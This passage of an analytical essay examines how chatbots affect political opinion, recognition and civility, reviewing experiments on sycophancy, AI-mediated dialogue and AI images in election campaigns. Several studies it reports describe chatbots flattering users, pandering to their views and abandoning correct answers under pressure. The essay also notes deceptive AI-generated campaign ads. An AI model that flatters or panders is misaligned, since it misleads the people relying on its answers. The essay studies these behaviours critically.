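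Burn-Murdoch has evidence about what chatbots tell people, but he is assuming how they act on it. Rosen-Birch overstates his case when he adds that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy, since Burn-Murdoch says in the article that his result holds after adjusting for it.

Another objection is that nudging users towards expert opinion may not moderate their politics. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) points out that expert consensus and moderate opinion are different things. The two coincide on vaccines, but if most economists opposed a popular rent freeze, a chatbot that conveyed their view would move many residents away from the middle of local opinion.

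In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews makes an argument similar to Burn-Murdoch's, but without the simulation. He distinguishes technologies that make people's views of reality diverge, such as the printing press and social media, from those that make them converge, such as American network television when there were three channels. He puts chatbots in the second group because they give nearly everybody the same answer until a user supplies some context. His example is the killing of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in her car in Minneapolis. When people on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over, it said she hadn't, which annoyed many conservatives.

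Convergence has drawbacks, as Matthews accepts. In 1961 the head of CBS dismissed the journalist Howard K. Smith for supporting the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the American South. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) adds that the old television consensus helped the American government wage a war based on lies. A demand for recognition often starts outside the consensus. If chatbots had existed in 1961 and had steered everyone towards moderate opinion, they might have calmed the argument over segregated buses but left Black passengers worse off.

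### Expertise without humiliation

The philosopher Dan Williams uses status to explain why people might accept from a chatbot what they would reject from an expert. The first half of his explanation comes from an earlier essay, which Roughly Daily's *Status is welcome, agreeable, pleasant, & hard to obtain in the world* quotes at length. He argues that people compete for prestige, partly by knowing things that others don't. Free advice from an expert can therefore resemble charity from a social superior. Some people would rather stay wrong than accept it, because accepting it means admitting that the expert ranks higher.

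Williams compares populists to Captain Snegiryov, the poor man in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* who tramples on money he badly needs out of pride. He thinks similar pride explains why populists reject experts so angrily. If they simply doubted the experts, they would ignore them. He thinks this would also explain why corrections fail, since fact-checking can't resolve a competition for status.

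He added the second half in a March 2026 essay on AI and public opinion. According to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, he argues that chatbots mostly convey expert opinion because companies compete to build the most intelligent and accurate systems. They can answer a person's particular doubts for as long as she likes without getting tired or rude, and without threatening her status, since no human expert gains by being right. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising", which Burn-Murdoch uses for this effect, to Williams's essay.

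The argument needs all of these premises:

1. Some people reject expert advice because accepting it would lower their status, and not only because they doubt it.
2. Chatbots convey roughly what experts think.
3. People don't feel humiliated when a chatbot corrects them.
4. They therefore accept corrections that they would refuse from a person.

Williams supports the humiliation explanation mainly by interpreting the tone of populist politics. He concedes a rival explanation, that voters distrust experts because so many of them are highly educated progressives with different values. If humiliation is the obstacle to trust, a polite chatbot removes it. But if voters are suspicious of progressive values, they will also be suspicious of a chatbot that leans to the centre-left, however polite it is.

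The second premise describes current models fairly well on factual questions. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports an experiment in which people who researched topics like immigration and climate change with an LLM gained as much political knowledge as those who used Google, though other research suggests that what people learn from LLM summaries may be shallower. The commercial reason Williams gives is less secure, because accuracy sells best where customers can check it. A firm that uses a chatbot for its accounts will find out if the totals are wrong, but the resident may never find out whether the council looks down on her district, so a chatbot that agrees with her about that may sell better.

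Some results count against the third premise. In one of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments, 801 people read an approving or disapproving reply to a personal dilemma, labelled as coming from either an AI or another person. If criticism from a person hurts people's pride more, participants should have accepted the disapproval more readily when they thought a machine had written it. But the supposed author made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The test isn't ideal, because participants were imagining themselves in someone else's dilemma and the human critic was an anonymous equal, not a professor.

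Naveed and Fain had people discuss policy with a chatbot instructed to be accurate, respectful and willing to disagree. Participants rated it as less respectful than an ordinary chatbot, which suggests that people feel a little disrespected when they are contradicted, even by a chatbot.

Earlier results are mixed. Salvi and colleagues found that people changed their views more when they thought their debate opponent was an AI, as Williams would expect. But labelling a message as AI-written hardly changed its effect on support for a policy. A better test would give people with little trust in experts the same correction from a chatbot, a professor and a neighbour, then ask whether they accepted it and whether they felt the source looked down on them.

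Privacy may matter more than how politely a chatbot corrects people. If the resident is wrong about the market hall's accounts, she can find out from a chatbot on her own phone and change her mind before the next meeting without anyone knowing. When someone summons Grok into a public argument on X, the technology is the same, but the loser is humiliated in front of an audience and a human opponent who can gloat.

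Williams expects chatbots to affect politics only "at the margin". He says most people pay little attention to politics, and that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would probably do more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in how people get information.

### Where the studies really disagree

Most of the apparent contradictions come from differences in design. The table compares the main studies of politics, personal advice and choices.

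| Study | Users | Subject | Chatbots | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Real | Politics | Ordinary, agreeable and disagreeable | A chat about pets |
| Cheng, Lee and colleagues | Real | Personal conflicts | Agreeable | A critical chatbot |
| Bisbee and colleagues | Simulated | Politics | Ordinary | Replies to other characters |
| Burn-Murdoch | Simulated | Politics | Ordinary | The user's starting opinion |
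| Conlon and Schwardmann | Real | Mostly economic choices | Ordinary and extra-sycophantic | No chat |
| Naveed and Fain | Real | Policy | Ordinary, accurate and two agreeable versions | One another |

To learn whether ordinary chatbots entrench people, researchers need real users, an ordinary chatbot and a control group that doesn't discuss the subject with it. Rathje and colleagues had all three in their first two experiments. So did Conlon and Schwardmann, who give the clearest answer.

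Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,500 people and gave each of them ten of thirty tasks, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot before deciding, while others decided without one. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It made 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and was agreeable and flattering in all thirty tasks.

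Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together on average. The effect was at least marginally significant in ten tasks, and the opposite effect appeared in only one. Before publishing, the researchers surveyed 249 experts, and 82 per cent predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

A chatbot that flatters its user can still inform her. The reported figures imply that the ordinary chatbot raised a typical opposing argument a little under half the time. Such arguments would make a big difference in the example of the east side. Suppose the resident knows that chatbots tend to agree, and assumes that half the time hers would give her a supporting item whatever the truth. By Bayes' rule, each supporting item then multiplies her odds by only 1.25, so three of them take her to about 2 to 1, or 66 per cent, instead of 89 per cent.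 An opposing item still halves her odds, because a chatbot inclined to agree with her would be unlikely to invent it. One opposing item after the three supporting ones therefore brings her back to about even.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people discount a chatbot's flattery in a similar way. The chatbot made frequent AI users' views converge more than other people's, as one would expect if experience teaches users to discount flattery. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic than users expected, the convergence mostly disappeared. But people probably don't discount flattery as neatly as the resident does. Arguments against a user's view were no more strongly linked to convergence than arguments for it, though a user who expected flattery should have given the opposing arguments extra weight.

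This makes Batista and Griffiths's result look like a special case. In their puzzle, the chatbot could only give examples, and it gave ones that fitted the user's guess. In most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, it could also supply facts and counterarguments. In both experiments, people became more confident after talking to an ordinary chatbot. Their accuracy also improved a little in the economic tasks that had a correct answer, so some of the confidence was justified.

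Political identity could still matter, because people's friends might shun them for changing their minds about abortion but not for investing too cautiously. The best evidence on the most heated subjects comes from Rathje and colleagues, whose ordinary chatbots had no detectable effect in either direction. Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference between their four chatbots in how often people changed their opinions about plastics, social media moderation and a four-day week. But with only about fifty people per chatbot, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

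How long someone has used a chatbot may matter more than any of this. All these experiments used short conversations, in which the chatbot started with little or no knowledge of the person. Matthews's argument for convergence is most plausible for such conversations, and his main doubt is sycophancy after long use. He suspects that it seriously misleads only a minority of users, but admits that he doesn't know. Even a minority could affect politics, since a few people write most of the posts. An experiment that followed real users for a year, with chatbots that remembered their earlier conversations, would be much more informative than another audit with simulated users.

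### Making chatbots less agreeable

Developers and researchers can reduce sycophancy. Naveed and Fain list attempts to retrain models on targeted examples and to adjust their internal activity as they answer. Their own method, giving the model written instructions, worked surprisingly well. They asked GPT-5.4-mini factual questions and then repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer. Under this pressure, the ordinary version was accurate 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 81.9 per cent for the version instructed to put accuracy first and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic version.

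Besides finding the accurate chatbot less respectful, participants in the policy discussions found it less satisfying than the other three and trusted it less than the ordinary one. They were also more likely to lose some confidence in their opinions after talking to it, which may have been the intended effect.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues fear that this could lead to ever more flattery. Their participants rated agreeable replies as better than critical ones, trusted them more and were about 13 per cent more willing to return for advice. But when researchers compare an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one, users don't seem to prefer the extra flattery. Naveed and Fain found no significant gain in ratings, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other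 models and found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic.

People may therefore already get about as much agreement as they like. If so, companies have little commercial reason to make chatbots more sycophantic. They also have little reason to make them more candid, because users would approve of them less. Cheng, Lee and colleagues want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release. Matthews expects lawsuits from people harmed by chatbots to put some of the same pressure on companies.

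The obvious compromise is a chatbot that is warm in tone but even-handed with the facts. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment gives some reason to hope this would work, since people enjoyed the validation, but it was the one-sided facts that changed their attitudes. The reason for the warm tone would have to be that it keeps users happy, however, because Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that flattery makes unwelcome information easier to accept.

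Developers could also have chatbots give a fairly generic first answer to a political question and let the exchange develop from there, as Cen, one of the researchers behind the MIT study, told Fortune they should. Residents with different politics would then start with the same facts. The later exchange carries more risk, because the chatbots in *AI Pandering* quickly adapted to the person they were talking to.

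An ordinary chatbot will usually give the other side's best arguments if a user asks for them, but she first has to suspect that she needs them. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments thought that the chatbots that agreed with them were the unbiased ones.

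## Whether a machine can give recognition or help people give it

When a resident asks a chatbot for help with her letter about the market hall, it may also praise her, saying that her campaign matters and that the council ought to value citizens like her. The council has never told her this. The praise may change how she feels about the council even if it doesn't count as recognition. If it does count, anyone with a phone can now get unlimited recognition, which people have fought over.

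### Why a chatbot's approval may be only an imitation

The argument that a chatbot can't recognise anyone has four premises:

1. Recognition has to come from someone whose judgement the recipient respects.
2. That person must be able to withhold it.
3. He must also have a standing of his own, so that each can hold the other to account.
4. A chatbot has no such standing, and no opinion of anyone that it could withhold.

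The first two premises come from Hegel's story of the master and the slave. The third is about obligations, because most theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think that mutual recognition makes each person accountable to the other. A neighbour who tells the resident that she has every right to speak at the meeting would be a hypocrite if he then shouted her down, whereas a chatbot that produces the same sentence hasn't committed itself to anything.

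Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, argue that chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities that respect between persons requires. Someone who complains to a company often wants it to acknowledge the wrong as well as send a refund. An indifferent helpdesk worker may not give that acknowledgement but, unlike a chatbot, could start to care. Van der Rijt and colleagues think people who treat chatbots as moral agents may fail to respect themselves.

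Chatbots can also imitate accountability. Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, describe one that got a calculation wrong and, when the user asked why, said it had been "lazy and overconfident". They argue that nobody was there to be lazy, even though the reply reads like a confession. In their view, chatbots reproduce the language of recognition without being subjects who can give it.

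### Four hard cases

Suppose the notorious councillor pays an assistant to praise his speeches. The assistant is a person with a mind and a vote, but his praise is worth little because he would give it whatever he thought. So being human isn't enough to make someone's praise valuable, as the second premise implies. The premise is harder to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot told to mark speeches strictly will criticise the bad ones. But withholding approval isn't enough either, since a spelling checker does that and nobody feels honoured to pass. Unlike the spelling checker, the councillor's assistant has an opinion of him, which he is hiding and could reveal if he resigned.

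The argument therefore depends on the claim that a chatbot has no opinion of anyone. Brosnahan and Lipińska assume, without trying to prove it, that current chatbots aren't conscious. Many people would agree, but anyone who doesn't has little reason to accept the conclusion.

Feeling better is poor evidence of having been recognised. A resident may feel calmer after writing in a diary about how the council treats her, but a diary has no opinions and cannot recognise her. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes research in which people benefited from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes, whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a person. Some of the benefit of talking to a chatbot may be the same as that of writing in a diary.

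Recognition from an anonymous crowd casts doubt on the first premise. The ward councillor can't name most of the people who voted for her and doesn't know whether their judgement is good, but she can still reasonably take 3,000 votes as recognition. She only needs to accept the voters as fellow citizens who are entitled to a view, not to admire each one's judgement.

A chatbot resembles such a crowd in one way, because it learned from the writing of a vast number of people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton calls its output "a synthesis of human empathy" and compares it to averaging many people's guesses at the weight of a cow, which cancels out their individual errors. That may well explain why the words are so good. But the people who wrote the original words were consoling somebody else and, unlike her voters,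 had formed no view of the ward councillor.

Suppose the resident has spent months exchanging messages with Tom, a neighbour who admires her campaign, and then learns that Tom is a chatbot. According to the argument, she never had recognition, only a mistaken belief that she had it. She would probably agree, which is why the discovery would hurt. But until then, the belief may have helped her confidence as much as a real admirer would have.

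In an experiment described in Nautilus, the psychologist Anat Perry and her colleagues asked 1,000 people to share a recent emotional experience. They told half to expect a reply from ChatGPT and half to expect one from a person, but AI wrote all the replies. People who thought a person had written theirs reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones.

### Replies to the argument

Taylor and Honneth valued recognition partly because it helps people think well of themselves. If a chatbot also does this, its defenders can argue that imitated recognition provides much of the benefit of the real thing. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, argue that simulated empathy could improve people's welfare and that it lacks some of the biases of human empathy. A member of the religious minority might get a more patient hearing from a chatbot than from her neighbours.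 *Third-party evaluators* also cites a study in which people felt equally heard by an AI and by a person when the researchers labelled both correctly.

This is a good reply about well-being, but it doesn't work well for politics. A chatbot can tell members of the minority every evening that they are full citizens, and the council may still refuse to license their festival. By Fraser's standard, that refusal is misrecognition no matter how respected they feel.

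The philosopher Arto Laitinen replies differently in *Robots and Human Sociality* (2016), arguing that robots can send real messages of recognition without being recognisers themselves. If the council approves the festival and its software prints the licence, the minority has received recognition from the council, not from the software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that institutions express the attitudes of the people who design and maintain them, and the same could be true of chatbots.

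The reply works better for equal respect than for esteem. A company can decide that its chatbot will treat every user courteously, and the chatbot then passes on a decision that covers the resident too. But esteem for an achievement requires someone to judge it. If the chatbot tells her that her speech was brilliant, no one has judged the speech, because nobody at the company has heard it.

A third reply is that recognition requires less than philosophers suppose. Brinck and Balkenius (2018), in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe it as acknowledging someone as an individual, which shows in behaviour. They think engineers could build such behaviour into robots, but they don't think charming robots already provide recognition. Using Honneth's theory, they argue that robots that play on users' emotions offer a deceptive relationship, deny users equal standing and put them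 in an undignified position. They blame the designers for this, which also fits the idea that machines carry human attitudes.

These replies narrow the original argument but don't refute it. A chatbot can pass on equal respect that people have decided to give, but its own praise isn't esteem. That conclusion leaves open how people will behave once they can have as much of its praise as they like.

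### Substitution and inflation

One possible effect of private approval is substitution, in which it reduces people's desire for public standing. The resident might feel appreciated enough after an hour with the chatbot to stop looking for applause at council meetings. Another possible effect is inflation, in which the chatbot's approval persuades her that she deserves more than the council gives her, so she resents the council more.

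A chatbot's approval can count with a person as respect received and also raise the respect she thinks she is due. Her grievance is the gap between the two, so it shrinks only if the first effect is larger. Suppose she thinks she is due 60 units of respect and receives 40, a gap of 20, and the chatbot then gives her 20 units of approval. If half of that approval counts as respect received and a tenth is added to what she thinks she is due, she receives 50 and thinks she is due 62, so the gap shrinks to 12. If a tenth counts as respect received and half is added to what she thinks she is due, the figures are 42 and 70, and the gap grows to 28. In general, if a share *s* of the approval *M* counts as respect received and a share *i* is added to what she thinks she is due, the gap changes by (*i* − *s*)*M*.

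If ordinary users accept the argument against machine recognition, they won't treat a chatbot's approval as respect, so *s* will be small. But *i* could still be large, because the resident only has to trust the chatbot's judgment of her speech, as a runner trusts a stopwatch, to expect more from the council. If she doesn't believe a machine can give recognition, inflation is therefore more likely than substitution, unless she also doubts the chatbot's accuracy. A user who thinks of the chatbot as a friend is the most likely to substitute its approval for other people's.

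Existing evidence covers parts of this. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, agreeable chatbots made people rate themselves more highly. This suggests that *i* is above zero, although thinking highly of oneself isn't quite the same as claiming other people's respect. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* cites a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries in which chatbots were nearly three times less likely than social media platforms to make users doubt their beliefs.

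As for *s*, people seem to discount approval from a machine. Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with more than 6,000 people. Participants rated the same messages as more supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them, and consistently chose a human over an AI when they wanted emotional engagement. Nautilus reports that 40 per cent of people in one experiment were willing to wait up to two years for a human reply, though saying so in an experiment is easier than actually waiting. Nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to the Association for Psychological Science, so many people evidently accept support from a machine when that is what is available.

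Loneliness is unpleasant but motivates people to seek company, and psychologists worry that chatbots could weaken this motive by relieving the feeling. If chatbots similarly weakened the motive to seek public standing, politics would be calmer, so the effect that worries psychologists might benefit the council. However, *Digital loneliness* (Jacobs, 2024) argues that AI companions provide an illusion of recognition while the underlying lack continues. Thornton fears that constant affirmation will alienate some users from other people, which is closer to inflation.

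None of this work measures both sides of the gap. To test the competing predictions, researchers could recruit a thousand people who have complained to their council and randomly assign each person a warm, approving chatbot, an even-handed one or none for six months. Every month they would ask participants how much respect they think they deserve from officials and fellow citizens, and how much they receive. They would also count participants' posts, letters and appearances at meetings. The counts alone wouldn't be enough, since someone who stops going to meetings may be content, sulking or spending her evenings with the chatbot instead.

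### From helping opponents talk to replacing them

AI could also help people give one another recognition. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun regulation and had them chat online in October 2022. In some pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3 for rewording messages before sending them. The suggestions restated the other person's point, affirmed that he was entitled to his view or made the message more polite. Senders could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions, and they accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 they received.

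The assistant mainly benefited the partners of the people who had it. Partners who received at least one reworded message, or would have if the user had accepted the assistant's suggestion, rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt understood. They were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect their political opponents in general, and about 6 points more willing after conversations that lasted the full planned length. People who used the assistant didn't feel better understood, as expected, since their partners had no help. Views on guns changed no more than in ordinary chats.

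This is encouraging because the assistant improved how opponents treated each other without telling either of them what to think. But the effects were small, and the researchers found no sign of them when they contacted participants nearly three months later. Only 44 per cent of participants had been in a full-length chat.

Later experiments have mostly replaced the human opponent with a chatbot. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, ran two experiments with 1,035 American adults, who knew they were talking to an AI. Participants gave their views on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy, and the chatbot argued against whichever of their views was most extreme. One version argued firmly. Another hedged and acknowledged the participant's points, and a third did the same and also asked questions,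 as a good listener would. A control group talked about firefighters.

| Comparison, both experiments combined | Less extreme opinions | Warmer feelings towards people who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Listening chatbot against firefighters | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Firm chatbot against firefighters | 0.28 | not reported, but apparently colder |
| Listening chatbot against firm chatbot | no significant difference | 0.55 |

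The figures are in standard deviations. The chatbot's arguments made opinions less extreme whatever its manner, but its manner did affect how people felt towards opponents. Compared with people who had the firm chatbot, those who had the listening one were also more willing to talk to a person who disagreed with them. This is good evidence that imitation recognition can change how people regard other people. Participants also reported a sense of mutual warmth with the chatbot, though by definition the warmth can't have been mutual.

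The first experiment alone found no significant effect on opinions, so the evidence for that effect depends on combining the two experiments. Hruschka and Appel measured everything immediately afterwards and had no human persuaders for comparison. Participants became more courteous to a courteous chatbot, but when they then replied to another participant on a different subject, they were no more courteous than anyone else.

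*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025) compares a chatbot with paid human persuaders and a plain text. Each reduced polarisation on immigration policy by roughly 10 percentage points. A leaflet may be enough if people only need to hear the arguments.

However, people may be more willing to listen to a chatbot than to a human opponent. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked American partisans to choose between a three-minute conversation about immigration with a human or AI opponent from the other party and time spent thinking about their own death. On average, they considered the conversation as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death if the opponent was human, but only 5.06 minutes if it was an AI. This fits Dan Williams's idea that disagreement is easier to bear when no rival can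 gain from it, though people may also expect talking to an AI to be less awkward.

In another of the five studies, 67 per cent of those who had talked to an AI playing a typical opponent then chose to talk to a real one, compared with 61 per cent of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. This small increase is evidence against the simplest version of substitution, in which talking to a machine replaces talking to people. It doesn't settle the matter, because the chatbot gave them an opponent's views and not approval. Feelings towards the other party also became warmer, but most of the change faded within a week.

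Justice doesn't always require warmer feelings. Hruschka and Appel warn that a minority's struggle for equal recognition may not call for depolarisation. If the council refuses the festival licence, a chatbot that makes worshippers feel kinder towards the councillors helps the councillors without giving the worshippers equal recognition.

### How help with respect can cheapen it

A respectful message from an opponent is valuable partly because he didn't have to write it. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people use someone's empathy to predict how close and committed that person will be in the future, and that empathy predicts less when it takes little effort or is automated. The same reasoning applies to political respect, because the resident wants to know whether the man who wrote "I can see why the hall matters to you" will listen at the next meeting.

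Suppose 100 of her opponents respect her and 100 don't. Without AI, 60 of the first group and 10 of the second send courteous replies, so a courteous reply comes from someone who respects her 86 per cent of the time. With AI, 95 of the first group and 80 of the second send them, and the figure falls to 54 per cent, so a courteous reply is almost no evidence of respect. A curt reply becomes stronger evidence of disrespect, because the share of curt replies that come from people who respect her falls from 31 to 20 per cent. An opponent who respects her but writes his own clumsy messages is therefore more likely to offend her.

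*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) warns of a similar race, in which everyone has to express more warmth to have the effect that unassisted messages once had. It found that people learn less about a sender's moral character from messages labelled as AI-assisted. The loss may not depend on how much the AI did. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people found advice labelled as coming from a human and an AI together no more empathic than advice labelled as coming from AI alone. Rubin and colleagues found that merely suspecting AI help made a human reply seem less supportive. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one reader of a letter of encouragement had wanted only a few words in the writer's "own voice".

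However, most people may not be suspicious yet. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI use is widespread. If so, AI-assisted courtesy will work for a while but lose its effect as people learn to doubt it.

Using AI can also be a sign of effort. Most of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) thought that someone who consulted an AI about their relationship was taking it seriously. One woman nearly cried when she discovered that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. A few others thought it insincere, although everyone interviewed had done it themselves. A mother has many other ways to show that she cares, so her daughter had good reason to interpret her use of the chatbot generously. The resident has less reason to be generous to an opponent she has met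 only online, because she knows much less about them.

The kind of effort the AI saves probably matters. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an assistant for people who write supportive messages on mental health forums, distinguishes the struggle to find the right words from the attention that shows someone has read and considered a post. An assistant that eases the struggle lets more people offer support, but if it also replaces the attention, it changes what the message means, even if the words are just as kind.

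By that standard, the three kinds of suggestion in Argyle and colleagues' experiment should lose different amounts of value. Politeness should lose little, because it was always easy to fake. Restating an opponent's point used to be fairly good evidence that the sender had read it, but a sender can now accept a suggested restatement without reading anything. The partners saw no tutorial about the assistant, so they probably took the restatements as the senders' own. Repeating the experiment with partners who know the sender may have help would show how much of the benefit remains.

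## AI images of candidates and their rivals in election campaigns

Campaigns use AI-generated pictures and videos to raise a leader's standing, degrade a rival, or portray supporters flatteringly. The images and videos don't have to fool anyone to do this. Michigan Public (2024) reports that in many countries the most visible AI content in that year's elections was memes that didn't hide their artificial origin. Politicians and their supporters often shared them openly.

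### Raising a leader

Prabowo Subianto had run for president of Indonesia twice as a strongman and lost both times. He was a general until 1998, when the army discharged him after soldiers under his command abducted democracy activists. For the 2024 election, his campaign used AI to draw him as a chubby-cheeked cartoon and put the image on billboards. His supporters called him *gemoy*, or cuddly.

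The cartoon, which nobody mistook for a photograph, presented a man with a reputation for intimidation as likeable to voters, many of whom were too young to remember 1998. He won about 58 per cent of the vote, but his running mate was the outgoing president's son, so it's unclear from the result how much the cartoon helped.

Other campaigns have borrowed a dead leader's prestige. At an event in southern India in January 2024, an AI version of M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018, praised the leadership of his son M. K. Stalin, then head of the state government. By Hegel's standard this praise was worthless, because a dead man can't withhold it. It could still help Stalin if the audience's affection for his father carried over to him.

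Donald Trump's AI images of himself rely more on dominance. In October 2025 he shared a video in which he wears a crown and flies a fighter jet that dumps brown sludge on people protesting against him. Earlier that year he had shared a video of a rebuilt Gaza with a golden statue of himself, which its maker said he had meant as a satire of Trump's vanity. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told PolitiFact that his administration's regular use of AI imagery is "a really normalizing force" for other politicians.

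### Degrading a rival

Many of the American attack videos of 2026 falsely show a rival with another politician. In the Republican primary for a US Senate seat in Texas, the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, used an AI video of the incumbent, John Cornyn, dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) describes an ad in Maine that showed a Republican candidate for governor holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that AI has let Republicans show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton.

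Dancing isn't shameful in itself, so the Texas video could lower Cornyn only in the eyes of people who already looked down on Crockett, and there were likely many of them among Republican primary voters. A Democrat might have thought slightly better of him after seeing it. The video also presents Crockett, who wasn't a candidate in that primary, as someone a respectable person should be ashamed to be seen with.

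Paxton beat Cornyn in May and then faced the Democrat James Talarico, who often talks about his Christian faith. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) describes an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico sits at a desk and rewrites the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary. He starts with a pen and ends by drawing his own crowned face in crayon on an open Bible.

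News reports disagree about how false the monologue was. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) calls it fabricated. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* says that Paxton's campaign based it on real remarks but changed some of the wording and removed some of the context. The crown and crayons make him look childish and vain, but they aren't really claims of fact.

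In Argentina's 2023 presidential race, AI images were used both to flatter and to insult the same candidate. The campaign of the economy minister, Sergio Massa, made posters in the style of Soviet propaganda that presented him as a hero, pointing at the sky while a crowd gazed up at him. His opponent, Javier Milei, also drew on communist imagery, sharing an AI image of Massa as a communist leader in uniform to make him look sinister.

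### Flattering supporters

Supporters also see people like themselves in the crowd on Massa's poster, united and important. In August 2024 Trump shared pictures, some of them AI-generated, of cheerful young women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, as if fans of the singer Taylor Swift had rallied to him. A conservative radio host in Florida, who didn't work for the campaign, had earlier made an AI picture of Trump with his arms around a group of smiling black supporters.

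Such pictures present supporters as part of a group that is bigger, younger or more varied than its critics think. This appeals to people who feel that others look down on them. But the fellow supporters in the pictures do not exist, so they have not given anyone esteem. The pictures can also offend real people by falsely showing their approval. When Swift endorsed Kamala Harris a month later, she mentioned the false images as one of her reasons for speaking out.

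### Why an obvious fake can still hurt

Suppose the notorious councillor posts an AI video of the ward councillor climbing out of a drain and curtseying to him. Every resident knows it is fake, but some may still feel a little more contempt for her afterwards. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that negative emotions about a public figure can persist even if viewers recognise the fake.

The video can also change what residents believe others think of the ward councillor, which they have to guess to judge how much she counts. If the video gets 5,000 likes, a resident may conclude that the city finds her ridiculous, though his own opinion of her hasn't changed. She then has to choose between ignoring the video, which may look weak, and answering it, which gives it more attention. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that candidates may have to spend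 more time combating misinformation instead of presenting their platforms.

People can show loyalty to a politician by sharing an absurd video of him, because doing so is embarrassing for anyone who wants to seem reasonable. Suppose the councillor has 100 devoted followers and 100 lukewarm ones. If 60 of the devoted and 30 of the lukewarm shared an ordinary photograph of him opening a playground, two-thirds of the sharers would be devoted. If 30 of the devoted and two of the lukewarm shared the more embarrassing drain video, 94 per cent would be. A more convincing fake would be a worse test of loyalty, since people might share it just because they believed it.

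Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, made a similar point about the 2024 American election. She told Huo (2024) that people used AI images to signal support for a candidate "almost like in a fandom kind of style". Campaigns could then repost the images and seem to be in on the joke. A supporter whose picture the candidate reposts gets attention, and perhaps some status among other fans, which gives the next supporter a reason to make something more extreme. That last step is a guess, but it fits what Brady and colleagues found about likes and outrage.

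### The American count in 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks campaign ads, keeps the best running count of AI in American political advertising. The table combines its totals from May, September and October.

| Count published or running to | Ads | Spending | Republican or pro-Republican sponsors | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
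| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 27% |

In 2024 the group had found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads. Greenwood (2026) adds in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the October total covered 34 states and that Democrats paid for 12 per cent of the ads. The later $187 million estimate that Deck reported covers the entire midterms.

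In Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), researchers find AI ads by following news reports of them, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and looking for AI visuals while they code other political advertising. They rely on AdImpact, a company that tracks media spending, for estimates of how much sponsors paid to run each ad.

This method must miss many ads, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and a good AI picture of a street or a crowd looks like stock footage. Journalists are far more likely to write about a fake Talarico with a crayon than about an AI-generated handshake, so the count probably overrepresents outrageous ads. Searching for disclaimers also overrepresents ads that disclose their use of AI, so the real share without a disclosure could be higher than the 69 per cent in the September count.

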